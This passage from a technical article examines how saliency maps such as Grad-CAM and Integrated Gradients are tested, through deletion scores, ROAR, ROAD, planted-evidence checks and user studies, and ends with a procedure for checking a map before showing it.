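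Newer methods search for an order with a good score. Gu and colleagues compared one such search with a simpler one on photographs that ResNet-101 classified correctly. The insertion score rose from 0.841 to 0.848, but the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. Schinagl and colleagues, whose AHA method also optimises both scores, call these scores proxy measures.

### Settings that change the score

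The size of the patches matters because networks can react strongly to scattered single pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently may therefore cause large changes in the score. Schinagl and colleagues trained their method on square regions 8 to 32 pixels wide so that it could not learn to exploit such reactions. Large patches, however, are too coarse to test whether a map's fine detail is correct.

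No replacement value is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues found that an oval patch of photograph on a plain canvas may be classified as a balloon, so they start the insertion test from a blurred picture, which has fewer sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings. But replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so deletion to black never penalises a map for leaving black pixels until last. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels no importance, and this version of the test cannot detect that flaw.

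Deletion and insertion scores also depend on which class is tracked. When Schinagl and colleagues made and tested maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one, Grad-CAM's deletion score on ViT-B/16 fell from 0.286 to 0.269 and its insertion score from 0.498 to 0.464. On misclassified images, the correct class starts with a lower probability, which reduces both scores, so the lower deletion score doesn't mean that the maps were better.

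### Pixel flipping

Deletion grew out of an older test, which flipped single black-or-white pixels in order of relevance. In 2015, Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs. They replaced regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, most relevant first, until 100 regions, or 15.7% of the picture, were gone. Their measure is the average fall in the class score f over the L steps, where x_k is the picture after k replacements:

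AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x_0) − f(x_k)], for k from 0 to L

They then averaged this over all the images. A larger average is better. For the boat classifier, the average is 0.6 for the first order in the table above and 0.28 for the second.

Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best, followed by the deconvnet and then the plain gradient. The deconvnet clearly beat a random order. The gradient did worse than random on SUN397, a set of scene photographs, but with the same classifier it at first did better than random on MIT Places. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 images were too far from the classifier's training data for its derivatives to be reliable.

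All five researchers had helped devise LRP, so the ranking needed independent confirmation. They also acknowledge that the gradient measures something slightly different from what the test does, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and the test replaces a region with random colours.

### ROAR: removing pixels and retraining

Covered pictures look unlike the network's training images, so its score may fall because the picture is strange and not because evidence is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. New networks trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

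Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network after each removal:

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most salient 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times.
4. Compare the result with random removal and with removal by an edge detector. Lower accuracy is better.

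On ImageNet, a bird dataset and a food dataset, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal at every level, although they had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad did not help. Two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of the noisy copies, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across those copies, which SmoothGrad averages out.

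Part of the failure may come from how the values are ranked. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the values in a single map, without averaging, made all three methods slightly better than random. Squaring does not change the order of positive numbers, so the gain must come from the treatment of negative values or colour channels.

ROAR also changes what the test measures, because the new network can learn to use different evidence. If someone covered the water in every boat photograph, a retrained classifier would probably learn to recognise the boats. Its accuracy would hardly fall, so a map that correctly showed the original classifier's reliance on water would score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence can delay the fall in accuracy, and they measure accuracy after removing several different fractions of the pixels to detect this redundancy.

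The ROAR paper includes a check on artificial data. Each example had 16 features that shared a strong common noise, and only 4 of them carried information about the label. The check removed the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until those 12 features were gone. A least-squares model gives weight to the 12 features because it can use them to estimate the common noise and subtract it. Removing them therefore damages that model, while a retrained one can cancel the noise with the 4 that remain. The paper takes the result as evidence that the test without retraining is misleading, but that test measured what the existing model used, whereas ROAR measured which information a new model could not replace.

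*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out another problem with retraining, which is that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If the blanked pixels trace the outline of a bird, the network can still use that outline to identify the bird. This might explain how guided backpropagation, which partly redraws the photograph, could do worse than random removal.

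Grad-CAM was not in the original experiment, but it did well in later ones on CIFAR-10. It was among the best methods in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), where Integrated Gradients did poorly. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of all pixels were gone. Grad-CAM was again near the top.

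The second paper suggests that Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth maps. As a test, the paper's own method was given smoothed maps, and it then did about as well as Grad-CAM. Removing the pixels highlighted by a smooth map takes out whole patches, whereas a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels that a network can use to infer the missing ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness. Some of the gap between Grad-CAM and the pixel-level methods therefore comes from the texture of the maps rather than their accuracy.

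### ROAD: removing pixels less visibly

ROAR requires training a new set of networks for every method and every level of removal, which is why the CIFAR-10 studies did not use ImageNet. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) avoids retraining by making the removal harder to detect. Its test, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. A removed pixel between neighbours with values of 0.4 and 0.6 becomes roughly 0.5, which avoids giving the network a pattern of grey dots as input.

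The paper ranked eight attribution methods with this filling, both with and without retraining. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. This is good evidence that ROAD can avoid the need for retraining, but it doesn't show that either ranking is right. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the bias linked to blurriness in ROAD as well.

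### Tests with planted evidence

Testers can check a map without deciding how to remove pixels if they design the picture or the network so that they know which pixels should matter. In one such test, they paste photographs of four classes into a 2 by 2 grid, make a map for each class, and record what share of the map's positive values falls in that class's cell.

A uniform map scores 25%. Any method that produces the same map for every class also scores 25%, however sharp the map looks, because its shares in the four cells add up to 100% and the score is their average. On VGG-16, guided backpropagation should score only a little more than this, because its maps changed little with the class in Nie and colleagues' experiments. It did highlight the relevant half of Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, but they had trained that network to ignore the other half whatever the label.

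The grid test can penalize a correct map, because an ordinary classifier may use several cells to score one class. For example, a cat in one cell may lower the score for "dog", and a map that correctly shows this gets a lower grade. The stricter design cuts the connections so that each class score depends on only one cell, which means any brightness in the other cells is certainly wrong.

How each method works mostly determines its result on the stricter test. The derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero for every picture. Integrated Gradients averages these zeros, so its map is blank there. Guided backpropagation's map is blank there too, because its signal travels back only through existing connections. Grad-CAM can fail, as it did on Taimeskhanov and colleagues' partly blind network, because it averages gradients over the whole grid.

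This is a strong test, but for only one kind of error. A map that coloured the whole connected cell evenly would pass without showing which pixels inside it mattered.

### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the settings of a deletion test affect its conclusions in medical imaging. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts from the ODELIA challenge, labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant, and kept 116 for testing. In their model, a vision transformer extracts features from each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines them into a prediction. The model classified 57% of the test scans correctly and was best at separating malignant scans from the rest.

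The seven methods were Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, last-layer attention, attention rollout and three ways of combining attention with gradients (Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR). Poolpol and colleagues removed patches in four ways. Three of the ways replaced the patches with a value darker than anything in the test scans, a value brighter than anything in the test scans, or the darkest value in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels unchanged but stops the transformer from taking any information from the chosen patches. The table gives the deletion areas for four of the methods and for a random order. Lower areas are better.

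| Method | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the methods are almost indistinguishable from a random order. All the areas are close to one third, which is the average confidence over the three classes for a model whose output doesn't depend on the scan. The black patches probably disrupted the model so much that their position hardly mattered. With attention masking, the best methods do much better than a random order.

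Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places in every column, and the differences between them are well within the margins of error. The replacement mainly changes whether the test can detect that a map is better than chance. Poolpol and colleagues therefore overstate these results when they conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. The lower places are less certain, partly because the paper gives two different deletion scores for GMAR under attention masking, 0.412 and about 0.445.

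Which method ranked first also depended on other settings. Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.637), ahead of Gradient Attention Rollout (0.621) and random (0.505). Gradient Attention Rollout ranked first when only the first 30% of the deletion steps counted.

The study also separates maps for a chosen class from maps that are the same for every class. Last-layer attention and attention rollout give the same map for every class, so comparing them with Grad-CAM for the tracked class is unfair. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random and worse than last-layer attention's 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from information about the class. However, the averaged versions also use absolute gradients, which could explain part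 of the rise.

The appearance of the maps did not reliably indicate these scores. In one malignant scan in the paper, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, but their deletion scores differed widely. In a scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had similar scores but produced visibly different maps.

Poolpol and colleagues advise testing maps numerically before interpreting them clinically, and they advise against judging an explanation by its medical plausibility. For transformers they recommend attention masking, with separate comparisons for class-specific and class-agnostic maps. They studied one task and one model of moderate accuracy, so their ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. Their advice on testing depends less on that ranking, because the black patches would have hidden the difference between a good map and a random one whichever method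 ranked first.

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, tested the Grad-CAM maps of a hand-sign classifier with deletion, insertion and weight randomisation, and concluded that its predictions depend on the signing hand. The classifier's accuracy was 96.37% on the ordinary test images but 85.18% on signers absent from the training data. A deletion test can confirm that the hand matters, but not whether the network relies on finger position or on features peculiar to the training signers.

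## What people can and cannot learn from a map

A map can pass the randomisation and deletion tests and still not help people make the decisions they wanted it for, such as whether to accept a diagnosis or which network to deploy. To find out whether maps help, researchers give the same decision to people with maps and people without them, then compare the results.

### The studies in the Grad-CAM paper

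Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. In one, 43 workers saw maps of photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, and named the kind each map was meant to show. They were right for 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps and 44.44% of the guided backpropagation maps, compared with about 50% for guessing. Guided backpropagation therefore gave the workers no usable information about the kind of object, and adding the Grad-CAM factor raised their accuracy to about 11 points above guessing.

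In the other study, 54 workers compared AlexNet with VGG-16, which is more accurate on the PASCAL photographs (a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20). They saw each network's map for a photograph that both had classified correctly, and rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16 averaged 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

Most of the preference for VGG-16 was thus already there with guided backpropagation, whose pictures barely depend on the class. With only one pair of networks, the study can't show whether the workers recognized the more accurate network or just preferred pictures with clean outlines.

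The paper's best-known example is a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on the top 250 image search results for each word. The network did well on held-out search results but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network, which raised accuracy to 90%.

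The repair worked, which is good evidence that the diagnosis was right. It is weaker evidence that the map was useful, because nobody tried to make the diagnosis without one. Sorting the errors by gender, or counting the men and women in the training images, would have led to the same repair. Many people would also suspect gender as a cue as soon as they heard what the classifier was for.

### A cue that nobody has mentioned

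A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task, like a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs after adding a tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and sound if no cue moved more than 10%.

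They then showed images with the tag to both kinds of network. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between each method's maps and an ideal map that is bright only on the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
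| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but also when the network ignores it. For the dogs, gradient maps from the network that ignored the tag matched the ideal slightly better than those from the network that relied on it. An engineer who saw a bright tag in those maps could easily reject a good network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. The experiment did not include Grad-CAM.

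An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On such images, the guided maps of the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75, while the other methods' maps had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods would reveal the fault. The lower figures are hard to interpret, because the speckled maps of two sound networks might differ just as much. But an engineer with only one network couldn't make this comparison anyway.

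Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues, but not the others. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning |
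|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, which the user defines with example images. People rejected the faulty network only with TCAV, and only after a warning.

SmoothGrad made people somewhat warier of the faulty network, lowering its median rating by a point to 3 while the sound network's stayed at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the warning did not change that median. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper, disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues.

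### Why a suspected cue is easier to confirm

Suppose a hospital tag appears on 2% of a classifier's X-rays. An engineer who looks at maps for 20 randomly chosen X-rays has only a 33% chance of seeing at least one with a tag (1 − 0.98²⁰). She also has to notice that the tag matters among the other bright patches, and the map has to be for the class that the tag predicts. If she already suspects the tag, she can choose 20 X-rays that have one and make maps for the class it predicts, as Adebayo and colleagues advise.

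If she already suspects the tag, she can also run a control by checking whether it lights up in the maps of a network trained without it, and so avoid the false alarms in the table above. Without a suspicion, any bright patch is a candidate, so she doesn't know which control to run.

Some cues have no location of their own. If a network relies on blur, a correct map is bright on the background, and a viewer will probably conclude that the network relies on the scenery.

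Once she suspects the tag, however, she hardly needs the map. She can paste the tag onto other X-rays and count how many predictions change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues decided which networks were faulty. The map would be most useful earlier, for helping her find something to suspect, but it did worst at that task.

### Predicting what the network will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can learn a network's rule from its maps. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and the network's predictions, with or without maps, and then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. Each person saw only one kind of map, and one group saw a control map that showed what stands out in the picture and was made without using the network. The control matters because any coloured overlay might make people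 pay more attention.

The researchers recruited 1,150 people and had about 240 usable participants for each of three tasks. The table gives accuracy relative to the group without maps, so 1 means no benefit. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covering patches) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
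| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the last session, people with Grad-CAM maps predicted its output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. This large effect is the best evidence that a heatmap can teach people about a bias. But the conditions were favourable, because the background is visible in every picture and a coarse patch on the snow is almost enough to identify the bias. Neither condition holds for a small tag that appears on a few images.

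For the leaves, the plain gradient did as well as any other method, probably because veins and leaf edges are too fine to show up in a coarse map. No map helped with the foxes, where half of the network's predictions were wrong.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show where to look but not what the network detected there. If the map for each kind of fox highlights the ears, the viewer still doesn't know which ear shape indicates which fox. In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This pattern comes from only three tasks, but it fits the other results. A method's deletion score did not predict how useful it was, and the two may even have had a slightly negative relationship.

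### Catching the network's mistakes

Someone who works with a classifier usually wants to know whether the present prediction is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, put this question to 320 members of the public. Everyone saw a photograph, the label from a ResNet-34 network and its confidence. Some groups also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map;
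- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the region that best preserves the class score;
- a map from a salient-object detector, which finds the main object and knows nothing about the classifier;
- the three most similar training images of the predicted class.

| Shown in addition to the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
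| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made practically no difference to how well people judged the network's labels on ImageNet. The network misclassified two-thirds of the photographs, half of those because the researchers had altered them to fool it, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. On the dog photographs, extremal perturbation and the similar images made people significantly worse at judging the labels.

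Heatmaps look more useful when Nguyen and colleagues leave out the altered photographs and weight the rest by how common each kind is in practice. On ImageNet, without people, a rule that accepted the network's label whenever its confidence was high enough was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.79%, and people who saw a heatmap reached up to 88.77%. But the salient-object detector's heatmaps produced gains of about this size too, so much of the benefit can't come from information about the classifier. On the dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the rule alone.

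Even among machine learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM averaged lower (68.00%) than the six who used similar training images (76.67%), although the groups were too small to prove much.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied how convincing a map makes a wrong prediction. They showed 50 people a bird species classifier's predictions one at a time, each with its Grad-CAM map. The participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

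In a harder task, 50 people saw four unlabeled maps for the same bird, one for each of four possible species, and were asked to choose the map for the correct species. Guessing would give 25%. They scored 71.2% when the network had been right and 26.4% when it had been wrong. When it had been wrong, they could identify the species it had predicted 53.6% of the time. The maps gave them some information about what the network had predicted, but almost none about whether the prediction was correct.

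Kim and colleagues interpret the accepted errors as confirmation bias, a tendency to find support for what one already believes. Their design can't show that the maps caused this bias, because they compared the results with chance rather than with a group that saw no maps. People may accept two-thirds of an unfamiliar system's answers even without maps. The study does show that the maps did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

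Participants still wanted the explanations. Across all the methods in the study, they said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9 points in a high-risk one.

Neither study found that a map's overlap with the object predicts how well people do. Nguyen and colleagues measured correlations between −0.12 and 0.22.

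### Chest X-rays

Medical studies have mostly compared maps with radiologists' outlines. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on 10 common findings. According to Ridley's trade-press article *Solving the 'black box'*, all seven located the findings less well than radiologists did. For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest for findings that were small or had complex shapes, and narrower when the network was more confident. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) also found that maps located pneumothorax (air around the lung) and pneumonia poorly. XRAI, which scores small patches instead of single pixels, did best among the methods it tested.

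A newer study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), recorded how often the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline. Across 520 findings, the brightest point was inside the outline for 57.5% with the convolutional network DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer ViT-B/16. The point that radiologists marked as most representative was inside the outline for 88.8%.

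Results depended heavily on the finding. In images from the hospital system that supplied its training data, DenseNet-121's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time, compared with 48.7% for all findings. An enlarged heart is big and always in about the same place, so a fixed dot in the middle of the chest might hit it nearly as often.

A hit rate can be low because the map doesn't accurately show what the network used, or because the map correctly shows a problem with the network, which used something outside the outline. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that people tend to overlook the second possibility. Overlap with an outline doesn't show which cause is responsible.

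A doctor who dismisses a flag because the map points somewhere odd may be dismissing a correct one. When DenseNet-121 correctly flagged a finding in one of the external datasets, the brightest point was inside the outline 68.7% of the time, so dismissing every flag with a misplaced map would throw out about 31% of the correct ones. With the transformer, the brightest point was inside the outline only 15.1% of the time, and the same rule would throw out about 85%. Grad-CAM also did poorly on transformers in earlier comparisons. A hospital that replaces its convolutional network with a transformer therefore shouldn't assume that the old heatmap software still works.

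Outlines also can't be used to study false alarms, because a healthy lung has no outline to compare a map with, so researchers have to observe doctors' decisions instead. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) asked three radiologists to judge 160 X-rays, first with only the model's prediction and then with a map as well. The set included 10 random maps and 10 maps drawn from the true outlines. This is a good precaution, because if random maps change as many decisions as real ones, that suggests a placebo effect. But the map always came second, so a second look at the X-ray could also explain any change of mind. Three radiologists are also too few to settle the matter.

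### A working procedure

The following procedure assumes that someone wants to show a map to a colleague, a client or a doctor.

**Record how the map was made.** Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The record should therefore include:

- the output: which class, whether it is a logit, a probability or a difference between two logits, and its value for this image;
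- the layer, and the size of its grid;
- the backward rule, including any parameter such as γ in layer-wise relevance propagation;
- the baseline, and the path if it isn't a straight line, or the noise level and number of copies for SmoothGrad;
- the scaling: absolute values, clipping, smoothing, and whether each map has its own maximum.

A caption could read: "Grad-CAM for the pneumothorax logit (probability 0.81), last convolutional layer of DenseNet-121, 7 by 7 grid, true gradients, negative values removed, enlarged by interpolation, divided by its own maximum."

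**Test it before anyone sees it.** The cheap tests come first, because a failure makes the rest unnecessary.

1. Choose the images at random, before looking at any maps. A set picked for its attractive maps can't support anything.
2. Make the map for a second class, and check that the two differ.
3. Randomise all the weights, several times, and make the map again. If it survives, stop.
4. Compare the map with one that ignores the network, such as an edge detector's output or a fixed blob in the centre.
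5. Cover the highlighted region and measure the change in the score. Then cover random regions of the same size. Use at least two kinds of replacement, since the breast MRI study found that black patches could hide the difference between a good map and a random one.
6. If there is a suspected cue, add it to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and count the changed predictions.

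If a map is meant to help people make decisions, its evaluation should also test those decisions. The test needs one group with no map, one with the real map and one with a map that ignores the network. Including the third group would have changed how several of the studies above are interpreted. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one of their Grad-CAM studies with 50 participants, so cost is not a good reason to skip the test, at least when the users don't have to be doctors.

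**Write only the sentence that the evidence supports.** The table uses the boat classifier from the section on deletion.

| Sentence | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "The boat score is most sensitive to small changes in these pixels." | A plain gradient map |
| "Relative to a black image, these pixels account for most of the rise in the boat score." | Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and a check that the values add up |
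| "Covering the water lowered the probability of 'boat' from 0.9 to 0.3 in this photograph." | The covering experiment, with the replacement stated |
| "The classifier often relies on water to recognise boats." | The same experiment on a random sample of boat photographs |
| "The network looked at the boat, so its answer is right." | No map can support this |
| "The maps show no tags, so the network doesn't use any." | No map can support this |

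The bird study shows that "the network looked at the boat", the conclusion people most readily draw from a heatmap, is little evidence that the network's answer is right. A doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction would learn more from the network's error rate on similar patients at the same hospital.
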